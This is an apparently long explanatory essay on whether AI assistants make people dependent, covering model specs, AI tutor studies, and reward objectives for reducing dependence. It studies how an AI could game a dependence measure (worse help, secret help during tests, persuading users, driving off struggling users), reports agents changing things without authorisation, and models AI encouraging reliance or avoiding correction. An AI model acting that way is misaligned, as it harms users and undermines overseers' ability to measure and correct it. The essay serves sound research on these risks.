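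OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI (2025) had earlier promised to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to use and customize the tool as they needed. The new wording is closer to the aim of reducing dependence, because being able to act for yourself can include managing without the tool.

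OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. This suggests that its models should write the whole program for someone who only wants a program, and teach someone who wants to learn. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. A model would be overstepping if it refused to help engineers because it had decided the country needed more competent ones.

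OpenAI is clearer about emotional dependence. It treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk and trains the model to discourage exclusive attachment to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. The company is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so someone who merely enjoys talking to ChatGPT would not count. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified its principles on relationships between its models and teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

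Principles this general don't settle the hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that several principles already determine the answers to many of its new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. One difficult case is a programmer who wants her bug fixed tonight but also wants to be able to fix such bugs herself by next year.

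Both documents set out how the models are meant to behave, and the models may not always follow them. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Learning modes

The main chatbots have an optional setting that makes their help more like a teacher's. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks questions, gives hints and checks the user's understanding. Users can turn it off mid-conversation. OpenAI built it by writing instructions for the existing model instead of training a separate one. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning. Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a learning style that leaves small parts of a program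 for the user to write.

Users choose the teaching mode themselves, so it is hardly paternalistic, but it mostly reaches people who already wanted to be taught. If they later turn out to be more skilled than other users, the mode may not be the reason.

There is little independent evidence about these particular products, but there is some about what people do when they can turn off an AI's limits. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 885 students used an AI that limited how much it would give away. Half of them turned the limits off when they had a control to do so. The same review mentions pupils whose AI only asked questions. They did the minimum at first and eventually refused to take part.

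### Training a tutor to hold back

The simplest way to make a language model hold back answers is to tell it to, as the researchers did with GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial. A developer can also train it with a reward. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, published in 2025, David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had a language model practise tutoring a simulated student, which was another language model. In simplified form, the tutor's reward was:

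$$\text{reward} = S - \lambda G$$

Here $S$ is how often the student solves the problem after the conversation. $G$ is 1 if other models, acting as judges, find that the tutor gave the answer away or taught badly, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the size of the penalty, $\lambda$.

Suppose students get a problem right 90% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after getting only hints. If the penalty for telling is 0.2, telling scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and hinting scores 0.6, so training teaches the tutor to tell. If the penalty is 0.5, telling scores only 0.4, so the tutor learns to hint.

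The penalty is necessary because the student is tested on the problem she has just discussed, so revealing the answer improves her score. A test on new problems a week later would give much less reward for revealing answers, but it would make training far slower if the students were people. Simulated students are quick and cheap, but they may not get bored, give up or open another chatbot as real students do.

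A fixed rule against giving answers treats everyone the same, however stuck they are. An AI tutor could instead follow the contingent rule, as some human tutors do.

### A tutor that responds to what the learner does

Hou and colleagues built such a tutor for beginners' programming tasks. They first broke each task into the decisions that the program depends on. One task was to write a bus-fare calculator, for example, and it didn't say whether a ride at exactly 9:00 counts as peak time. If a learner gets stuck on that decision, or asks the tutor to write the program before making it, the tutor goes through up to four steps:

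1. It asks her which fare applies at exactly 9:00, and points her to the part of the task that matters.
2. It asks again with a specific hint.
3. It works through a similar decision in a smaller problem, such as when a car park's evening rate begins, and asks her to apply the same reasoning.
4. It makes the decision itself, explains why, and carries on.

As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the first step for the next decision. This reduces help faster than the rule Wood and Wood programmed, which lowered it one level at a time.

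The researchers compared this contingent tutor with one that answered or wrote code whenever asked, and one that only asked questions unless the learner was giving up. All three ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each participant did three Python tasks, one with each tutor, in a balanced order. Of the 162 adults who began, 131 finished all three tasks, and the analysis covers only those 131.

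| Average per session | Answers on request | Contingent | Only asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner asked the tutor to write something for her | 51% of sessions | 50% | 24% |
| Tutor put its own work into her plan or program | 24% of sessions | 48% | 9% |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Messages from the learner | 5.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Effort she reported, from 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
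| Frustration she reported, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.44 | 2.73 |

People reported more effort with the contingent tutor than with the one that answered on request, although the contingent tutor put its own work into their plans and programs twice as often. Hou and colleagues conclude that how much work a tutor does is separate from how much it makes the learner decide. A teaching assistant therefore doesn't have to limit its help. It can write a lot of code as long as the learner has decided what the code should do.

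One of the paper's headline results is less impressive than it looks because it compares counts of different things. The paper reports that the contingent tutor "surrendered the full answer" in 6% of sessions, compared with 16% for the tutor that only asked questions and 60% for the one that answered on request. The 60% is the share of sessions in which the tutor produced a complete program. The 6% and 16% are the shares in which a safety rule made the tutor give way because the learner said she was giving up or had been stuck for many rounds. The 6% figure therefore shows that few people became desperate with the contingent tutor, which wrote complete programs about as often as the tutor that answered on request.

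The study also shows why it can be hard to tell when to reduce help. A human tutor does so after a correct answer, but these learners often didn't answer the tutor's questions. After the tutor's first question, the learner's next message resolved the difficulty only 37% of the time. Many learners just corrected their plan, pasted in code or wrote that everything was fine. The tutor often had to guess whether such a response was good enough, and sometimes treated a long message as a sign of progress.

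The researchers looked at 515 occasions on which the tutor had reduced its help, to see whether it later had to make the open decisions itself. Long explanations predicted this no better than short replies. Whether the learner was dealing with the right decision did seem to matter. The tutor later had to make 29% of the open decisions when she was, and 40% when she wasn't. The difference of about 11 points is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 22 points.

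The study tested ways to keep people thinking while they have help. It didn't show that they became better programmers, because nobody tested them without a tutor. They were slightly more likely to say they could do the task alone after using the contingent tutor, but the difference could be due to chance. Hou and colleagues propose running the tutor throughout a course and testing students later without it, which would provide evidence about dependence.

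### Teaching people to use AI better

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, tested metacognitive scaffolds for office work in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. These scaffolds prompt people to plan and check their own thinking. The researchers asked 297 American adults to write two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about introducing hybrid work at a client's company.

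For the first brief, about half the participants had the scaffold. When they typed a request, the program prompted them to state what message they wanted to convey, who would read it and what the reader should do afterwards. It then offered choices about how to analyse the problem and structure the brief before producing a draft. The other participants had an ordinary chat window, as did everyone for the second brief.

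People with the scaffold wrote better first briefs, by 0.29 standard deviations, and better second briefs, by 0.21, when they no longer had it. Another language model did most of the marking and agreed only moderately with human markers, but the humans also preferred the scaffolded group's work in both tasks. On the second brief, that group gave the AI clearer goals and broke the work into more parts. Their prompts scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the other group.

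Three days later, the researchers asked people what they had written about. Among those who had used the scaffold, 65% could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of those who had used only the ordinary window. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. Only 159 people replied, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the test was easy, since either of the two topics counted as correct, and most of those who had used only the ordinary window still couldn't name one.

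The scaffold was faded in that people did the second task without it, but they still had the AI, so the study measured assisted performance both times. Someone who learns to write better instructions for an AI may be no better at writing a brief without AI, and her assistance gap may even grow. Kewenig and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they don't think such support must eventually be removed. They do want scaffolds that fade as people learn, so that workers are more capable when AI systems change or are unavailable.

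The experiment also shows how much people will delegate if nothing stops them. In the second task, 119 of the 297 participants (40%) copied at least half of the task's wording into the chat instead of saying what they wanted, even though the five best briefs would each earn a £20 bonus.

People can also learn without being made to work harder. Kewenig and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good examples written by AI. They put in less effort while practising, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. In another study they cite, students who had to come up with their own ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without it. Researchers tested each of these methods by measuring how people did without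 the AI.

### What assistants do in practice

*HumanAgencyBench*, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. Language models write the test requests in the voice of a user, and another model scores the assistants' replies. One of its six tests, Encourage Learning, checks whether an assistant helps a user learn instead of just giving the result. Others check whether it leaves important decisions to the user and whether it keeps social boundaries.

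The researchers found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between companies and between tests. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values. More capable models weren't consistently more supportive, so we can't assume the problem will go away as AI improves. The results cover models from 2025, most of which have since been replaced. Because the users were simulated, the results also can't show whether anyone learned anything.

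Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them. The models rated whether a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. For each of these risks, fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential. About one in 2,500 showed severe reliance or dependency. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 such conversations daily.

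These rates are weak evidence about skill loss because Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment in itself. A programmer who gets every fix from Claude and can no longer debug without it could have thousands of conversations that all receive the lowest rating, and only a test without Claude would reveal the problem.

### Whether companies gain from dependence

Anthropic says that Claude is central to its commercial success. It is reasonable to suspect that companies whose income comes from people using AI will not try very hard to make people need it less. This suspicion is based on some good evidence about users and a guess about how companies respond.

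Evidence suggests that people often dislike help that is good for them. In the Microsoft experiment, participants with the scaffold did better work but rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the work more demanding, though the extra demand disappeared when the scaffold was removed. Hou and colleagues' participants found the contingent tutor more frustrating than the one that simply answered. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Since companies use people's ratings in training, they could train an assistant to encourage dependence without intending to.

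However, ratings can change once people see the results. Sharma and colleagues found that approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted on a value judgement or message that wasn't really theirs. A company that asked people a month later whether the help had been good for them might train a rather different assistant.

How much a company gains from heavy use also depends on how it charges. If a subscription costs £20 a month and each conversation costs the company 10p to run, a customer who has 150 conversations a month earns the company £5, and one who has 30 earns it £17. A customer who learns enough to cancel earns it nothing. So the company does best with customers who don't use the AI much but feel they couldn't give it up.

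The calculation changes if customers pay for each use. OpenAI charges software developers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists prices for GPT-6.1 Terra starting at $1 per million tokens sent to the model and $5 per million it writes. Teaching can then bring in more money in the short run, since learners sent the contingent tutor more than three times as many messages as they sent the tutor that answered on request. The company would lose income only later, if learners learned enough to stop asking.

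Companies sometimes give up a little of their users' approval. In October 2026, OpenAI updated a version of ChatGPT, mainly for people on free or cheap plans, to be more concise and less flattering. Users may well have liked the flattery, though OpenAI also saves money when answers are shorter.

A company might want capable users for several reasons, though these are mostly conjecture. Someone who can check an AI's work is less likely to publish its mistakes and blame the company. Schools and employers often pay for the AI their pupils and staff use, and may prefer a product that leaves them more skilled. People who know their subject can give an AI harder and more valuable work.

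Most of these reasons lead a company to want customers who are good at working with AI, which is the skill the Microsoft scaffold taught. They give the company much less reason to care whether those customers could manage without AI. An employer has more reason to care, because it suffers when the AI fails and nobody can take over. It can also refuse to buy an AI system unless people are tested on how well they work without it.

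## Defining dependence without rewarding harm

A developer who wants to train an AI to make people less dependent on it has to choose a measure of dependence, and the most obvious measure rewards some very bad behaviour. The programmer who finds 90 of 100 bugs with an AI and 50 without it has an assistance gap of 40, and the developer might reward the AI for shrinking that gap to 10.

### Seven ways to shrink the gap

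The AI could earn this reward in at least seven ways. The figures below are invented, but each case follows from treating dependence as the difference between two scores.

| What the AI does | Score with the AI | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches her to debug | 90 | 80 |
| Gives her worse help | 60 | 50 |
| Steers her towards easier programs | 98 | 88 |
| Gets her to use another company's AI | 90 | 80 |
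| Helps her secretly during the test | 90 | 80 |
| Persuades her that some bugs don't matter | 60 | 50 |
| Drives away the users with the largest gaps | 90 | 80 |

The developer wanted only the first of these. It is probably the slowest, because the user may need months of practice, while the AI can start giving her worse help today. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, so the AI could easily learn to give worse help first.

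Some of the other methods might not look harmful. If the AI keeps suggesting simpler versions of her projects, she finds more bugs both with and without it, and she may be pleased, but she has given up the programs she used to attempt. If she opens a rival assistant when she loses this one, her score of 80 includes the rival's help, and she would still find only 50 with no AI. The AI could also help her secretly by leaving comments next to the bugs before the test begins.

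An AI can lower measured dependence through persuasion if the measure counts only the bugs a programmer cares about. Suppose she finds 90 bugs with the AI and 50 without it. If the AI convinces her that 30 of the extra 40 merely slow the program down and aren't worth fixing, the counts become 60 and 50. She may be right to ignore some of those 30, which makes this kind of persuasion hard to forbid.

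The last method uses an average, which can fall even if nobody learns anything. Suppose the AI has four users, one with a gap of 10 and three with gaps of 50, so the average is 40. If the AI is so annoying that those three cancel their subscriptions, the average falls to 10.

AI agents already do unwanted things while pursuing a goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models reached the goal in 89% of runs. In 15% of all runs, they changed or sent something without the user's authorisation, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports that leading coding agents averaged over 95% accuracy on its tasks but succeeded safely in only 37% of cases. These agents overstepped on harmless requests, which is different from exploiting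 a reward. But the results show that a high success score doesn't mean an AI acted safely or with permission.

### A better objective, in five steps

A developer can close the loopholes one or two at a time:

1. Reward unaided performance instead of the gap. Giving her worse help no longer earns anything by itself, because she still finds only 50 bugs alone.
2. Require that assisted performance not fall below 90. Otherwise the AI could force her to practise by refusing to help with work she has to finish.
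3. Fix the tasks and the people in advance. The test then includes hard programs even if the AI has steered her towards easy ones, and slow-running code even if it has persuaded her to ignore it. People who stop using the AI still count.
4. Take away all comparable AI during the test. A rival assistant can no longer stand in for her own skill.
5. Have someone other than the AI or its developer run the test. This makes secret help much harder.

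In symbols, the objective is now:

$$\text{maximise } U \quad \text{subject to} \quad A \geq 90$$

Here $U$ is her unaided performance and $A$ her assisted performance, both on the fixed tasks. This rule reverses Di Santi and Florida's, which maximises assisted performance and requires only that unaided performance not fall. Unlike theirs, it rewards the AI for teaching a trainee something new.

The floor of 90 should cover work she needs done but not practice she has agreed to. An assistant that gives a hint before a fix lowers her assisted performance during the lesson, so a floor that covered lessons would rule out most teaching. The floor also needs a time limit, or the AI could meet it while taking a week to help her find all 90 bugs.

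Counting people who leave is hard because a developer can't make former customers take a test. Hou and colleagues analysed only the people who finished all three of their tasks. If a training reward also excluded people who dropped out, the AI would get a higher reward for losing users who were struggling. The developer could instead keep each departing user's last unaided score in the average, so that the AI gains nothing when they leave.

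Deciding which tools are comparable also takes some judgement. A programmer without AI would still have a search engine and software that checks for common errors. A sensible rule is to remove whatever she would probably lose along with the assistant. If the AI has written her a small checking program that runs on her own computer, she could keep it for the test because it would still work during an outage, though she might be stuck if the program broke.

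### What the better objective misses

An AI could meet all five conditions and still serve her badly. It could drill her on the kinds of bug the test usually contains, so that she finds 80 bugs in the test and 55 in her next real program. Testers can make this harder by using new problems and changing the mix. Di Santi and Florida's simulation, for example, includes periodic tests on harder versions of familiar tasks and unfamiliar combinations of them. But the testers still have to decide which problems to include, and the AI has no incentive to teach anything they leave out.

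The AI may even have a reason to let her other skills decline. Suppose she has ten hours a month for practice and spends half of them learning to explain her code to colleagues. If the test covers only debugging, the AI earns the most reward by moving all ten hours to debugging. One remedy is to stop increasing the reward once she reaches the level she needs. If she needs a score of 80, the AI gains nothing by pushing her to 85 while her explanations get worse.

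The objective also doesn't account for the burden that learning puts on her. The AI could nag her into practising for two hours every evening, or frighten her about losing her job. She could set a limit on practice time, though the AI might then talk her into raising it.

Taking an AI away for a test can also be dangerous. Suppose ambulance dispatchers make a serious error in 1 call per 1,000 with an AI and 5 per 1,000 without it. The service trains them and wants to know whether the unaided rate has fallen to 4 per 1,000. To detect this difference reliably, it would need about 70,000 calls without the AI before the training and another 70,000 afterwards. The first 70,000 alone would result in roughly 280 extra errors.

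Simulated calls avoid this harm, and trainers need far fewer calls if they choose difficult cases. The service could also ask dispatchers to record their decision on a real call before the AI's recommendation appears. That would measure their judgement without removing the AI, but it would take a few seconds that a patient might need. Dispatchers may also think less carefully when they know a recommendation is coming.

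### Less dependent than when, or than in which world?

Even with a perfect test, whether a score is good depends on what you compare it with. Suppose the programmer could find 75 bugs alone before she used any AI, 50 when the developer began this training, and 60 a year later.

| Compared with | Unaided score | Verdict on her 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The day the training began | 50 | Gain of 10 |
| The day before she first used AI | 75 | Loss of 15 |
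| A world where she never used AI and kept practising | 85 | Loss of 25 |
| A world where she used a rival assistant instead | 45 | Gain of 15 |

The first two comparison scores could come from her records. The other two describe things that never happened, so researchers have to estimate them, ideally by randomly assigning similar people to another assistant or to none. The textbook group in the Turkish school trial had no assistant. Groups like that will become harder to form as fewer people work without AI.

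Researchers met this problem earlier when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects, meaning damage that the designer forgot to forbid. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the AI's reward:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta\,d(s, s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the state of the world after the AI acts, and $s'$ is a baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far the two states differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The proposed $d$ is relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the AI can reach each possible state. If the AI could reach all ten states from the baseline, and breaking a vase puts two of them permanently out of reach, $d$ is 0.2.

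They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the AI began. In a simulated sushi restaurant, this baseline leads the AI to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had never done anything. The AI rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back to break, as it would have done anyway.
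- The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing at the latest step only. This avoids both problems, provided the calculation includes delayed effects.

Similar problems would arise with dependence. If the AI loses reward whenever the programmer does worse than she did on her first day, it has a reason to talk her out of becoming a manager, since her debugging would get rusty. If it loses reward for any difference from a world without the AI, it could teach her enough to pass a test and then let the skill lapse.

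The stepwise baseline fails in another way once she is dependent. If the AI does nothing today, she misses her deadline, so helping her looks like the safe choice. But she might have met the deadline alone if the AI hadn't done her debugging for the past year. Under this baseline, the AI gets credit for preventing a failure that its own earlier help made likely.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that inaction is not always a safe baseline, since an AI driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. In another of their examples, an AI that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind it, because the wind might knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the AI once for opening the door, whether or not it then closes it. Restoring a skill that earlier help has eroded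 is like closing the door, and the stepwise baseline wouldn't reward that either. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows useful undoing but prevents harmful undoing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the AI could pursue various other goals:

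$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \left|Q_i(\text{action}) - Q_i(\text{nothing})\right|$$

$Q_i$ is how well the AI could do on goal $i$ after acting or doing nothing. If it could score 8, 5 and 2 on three goals after acting, and 6, 5 and 3 after doing nothing, the penalty is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Gains count as well as losses, partly because an AI that avoided correction would become better able to pursue its goals. The goals can be random, and in simple grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects that the designers hadn't specified.

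Neither method measures human dependence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) observes that both consider what the AI's actions rule out from its own perspective, not what people are able to do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that a state can remain accessible entirely because of other agents, so a reachability measure shows no change. For example, the programmer can still get a working program as long as the AI repairs it. To detect her dependence, the measure would have to track what she could reach without the AI.

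Later work has kept these ideas but changed the comparison. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks attainable utility preservation fourth of five objectives, above only usefulness, and measures change from the current state of the world. Because this baseline moves forward over time, it can make gradual loss look trivial. If each fix lowers the programmer's skill by 0.01 points, no single fix seems to matter, but 2,500 of them lower it from 75 to 50. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a list of permitted actions, which avoids the need to guess what would otherwise have happened. Such a list could catch secret help during a test, but it would miss skill loss, because the programmer authorised every fix.

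Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, compares people with their earlier, unassisted selves. In his model, $\varepsilon$ is the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Messages that encourage reliance raise $\varepsilon$ at a rate $\eta$, and $\varepsilon$ fades at a rate $\delta$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.02, someone who starts by following the advice 20% of the time ends up following it about 83% of the time. Oberman shows that an AI rewarded for approval in each round may encourage reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort. In one example, the best strategy never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a developer who tested only shorter sessions would not detect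 the problem.

Oberman acknowledges that the model captures a loss of control but not a loss of skill. Whenever the person ignores the advice, she performs as well as she did at the start, however long she has gone without practice.

For the programmer, the fairest comparison seems to be her own score before she used AI, because it is on record and the AI can't change it. A trainee's earlier score would be too low a target, so a trainee needs an outside standard, such as the level a qualified programmer should reach. Researchers still need a comparison group to find out whether the AI caused a loss.

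### The amplification and delegation metrics

Di Santi and Florida want to distinguish amplification, in which a person and an AI do better together without the person losing skill, from delegation, in which the AI gradually takes over. They propose four measures. One is the dependency ratio described earlier, the AI's score over the joint score. Another, the human reliance index, is 1 minus that ratio, so it adds no information. The third, the amplification index, is how far the pair beats the better of the two working alone:

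$$\text{amplification index} = \frac{Q_{HA} - \max(Q_H, Q_A)}{\max(Q_H, Q_A)}$$

The fourth is drift, the rate at which unaided performance changes between tests. Suppose the AI finds 80 bugs alone, and the programmer and the AI together find 90:

| Her unaided score | Assistance gap | Amplification index | Dependency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.125 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.89 |
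| 85 | 5 | 0.059 | 0.89 |

Like the dependency ratio, the amplification index doesn't change if she learns to find 80 bugs alone, as the developer wanted. If she reaches 85, the index gets worse because her own score becomes the baseline. An AI could also improve both figures by doing badly when tested alone. If it found only 45 bugs by itself while she was still at 50, the index would rise to 0.8 and the ratio would fall to 0.5, a ratio that Di Santi and Florida's rough guide classes as balanced collaboration.

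That leaves drift as the only measure of whether she has learned or lost anything, and it fails in the paper's own simulation. Di Santi and Florida simulated 1,000 people who learned from working alone and lost skill from using AI. In one experiment, they varied how fast skill faded among people who sometimes used AI. Final skill ranged from 0.33 to 1, and unaided performance from 0.61 to 0.71, but average drift stayed almost exactly zero. Even when people used AI for everything and kept very little skill, drift was only −0.0004, far too small to distinguish from chance.

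This is probably because the researchers calculated drift at the end of each run, when skill had already settled. A programmer whose score fell from 75 to 50 and stayed there for a year also has zero drift, so she satisfies the rule that unaided performance must not fall. The rule would work better if it compared each score with her first one instead of the one before it.

The simulation's main finding about amplification is also less informative than it sounds. Across 2,640 combinations of settings, people and AI together never beat the better of the two alone, because whenever a person used the AI, the result was the AI's. Di Santi and Florida then added a term that gave the pair extra credit for the person's skill. The amplification index became positive in 46% of 1,215 runs, but that follows almost directly from the new term. If the person's skill is 0.6, the AI's is 0.7 and the interaction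 strength is 1, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.42 = 1.12, which is above a perfect score unless the result is capped. Di Santi and Florida present the change as a test of the model's structure, not a law of human behaviour, and they have no human data.

The framework's most useful part is the regular test without AI. A developer could report the unaided scores alongside the assisted ones and would learn little more from the ratios.

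### When dependence changes what people want

Someone who loses a skill may also stop wanting it. Suppose the programmer is proud of her debugging when she first gets an AI. Two years later, she says debugging is tedious and she is glad to be rid of it. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a desire that people have adjusted to fit their circumstances.

Russell's idea of taking an AI's aim from people's own preferences is a problem here because an AI that perfectly reads a user's current wishes has no reason to teach her. Her satisfaction isn't a reliable guide to harm either, since Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for conversations with more potential to disempower people.

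*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models an AI whose actions can change a person's preferences as well as the world. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three rounds the ratings total +100, so an AI that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him, even though he did not want that at the start.

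They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a flaw in each. Their objections apply to the programmer roughly as follows:

| What the AI goes by | Problem |
|---|---|
| Her wishes at each moment | It may gain by making her content to lose the skill |
| Her wishes at the end | The same, and her early objections count for nothing |
| Her wishes at the start | It holds her to debugging even if she has good reasons to drop it |
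| The wishes she would have had without the AI | Nobody can observe them, and the AI can't help her improve on them |
| Her current wishes, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her wishes at the next step only | A quick fix may please her every time |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Only what all her possible wishes favour over having no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

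The fourth and fifth answers bring back the baseline problem, because they depend on how her wishes would have developed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single answer is right, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help each other acceptably without settling the question.

The programmer's case is easier than Bob's in one respect, because her earlier and later selves both want working programs and disagree only about whether she should be able to repair them, whereas Bob's want opposite things. Both of her selves might accept an assistant that fixed every urgent bug and offered some practice, though her earlier self might still have preferred no AI to the risk of losing the skill.

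Setting the test tasks in advance also helps, because her score then falls if her skill does, whether or not she minds the loss. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users. These check-ins would be more useful if they included her test results, since people often don't notice that they have learned less. A programmer who sees that her score has fallen from 75 to 50 might ask for lessons. If she still prefers to leave debugging to the AI, the case for overriding her is much weaker, though she may feel that way partly because it has fixed her bugs for two years.

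## Maximising human power instead

A developer could reward an AI for how much people are able to do, instead of measuring their dependence. The AI then doesn't need to know what people want. If the programmer stops caring about debugging, her ability to debug still counts, so the AI can't raise its score by making her content to lose it.

The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about later states of the world:

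$$E = \max I(A; S') = \max\left[H(S') - H(S' \mid A)\right]$$

Here $A$ is what a person does and $S'$ is the state of the world some steps later. $H(S')$ is an observer's uncertainty about that state before learning what she did, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards. The maximum is the highest value she could produce by choosing among her possible actions with any set of probabilities.

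Suppose she can enter any of four rooms. If she picks one at random, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out where she went, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the observer knows which door she took, no uncertainty remains, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. With eight rooms it is 3 bits. Adding a second door to the same room doesn't increase her empowerment. If a machine sends her to a random room whatever she does, her empowerment is 0, even though she could end up in any of the eight.

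### More power and more dependence

Suppose a woman has keys to four of eight locked rooms. She then gets access to an AI that opens any door she asks it to. She stops carrying her keys and loses two of them over the next year.

| | Rooms she can enter | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrives | 4 | 2 bits |
| With the AI | 8 | 3 bits |
| After the AI leaves | 2 | 1 bit |

The AI has made her more powerful and more dependent. If it maximises her empowerment and expects to always be there, it has no reason to look after her keys, because she can enter all eight rooms with or without them.

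A developer could calculate the user's empowerment as if the AI were gone. This would count the lost keys but miss lost skill, because empowerment measures what the user's actions could bring about, whether or not she knows which action to take. A programmer who has forgotten how to debug can still type any program she could type before, so her empowerment over the code hasn't changed.

### Helping without guessing the goal

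Researchers first used empowerment in assistants to deal with a different problem, which is that a machine may guess a person's goal wrongly. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, imagine someone whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to where it thinks she is going, or it could clear a path and let her walk wherever she likes. They train an assistant to do the second by adding her empowerment to its reward:

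$$R = R_{\text{task}} + c\,E_{\text{person}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets how much empowerment counts.

They tested this on a grid where a simulated person starts in the centre, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant can move. Over 100 trials with different goals, the results were:

| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
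|---|---|---|
| Infers her goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers her goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Assistants that inferred the person's goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but people took longer to reach the goal.

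Du and colleagues also had people play the spacecraft-landing game with an assistant. Empowerment takes too long to calculate in such a game, so they rewarded the assistant for how widely the craft's possible final states varied. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often. Because they had the assistant's help, this doesn't show that they became better pilots.

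*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimates empowerment with neural networks instead. Its assistant learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction, because that means the action made a difference.

The hallway example makes empowerment look better at protecting independence than it is. Maximising empowerment favours clearing the path only if the robot can't take orders. If the robot carries her wherever she points, she still decides where she ends up, so her empowerment is as high as if she had walked. She could lose the ability to walk without losing any empowerment, as long as the robot kept obeying her.

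### When helping one person disempowers another

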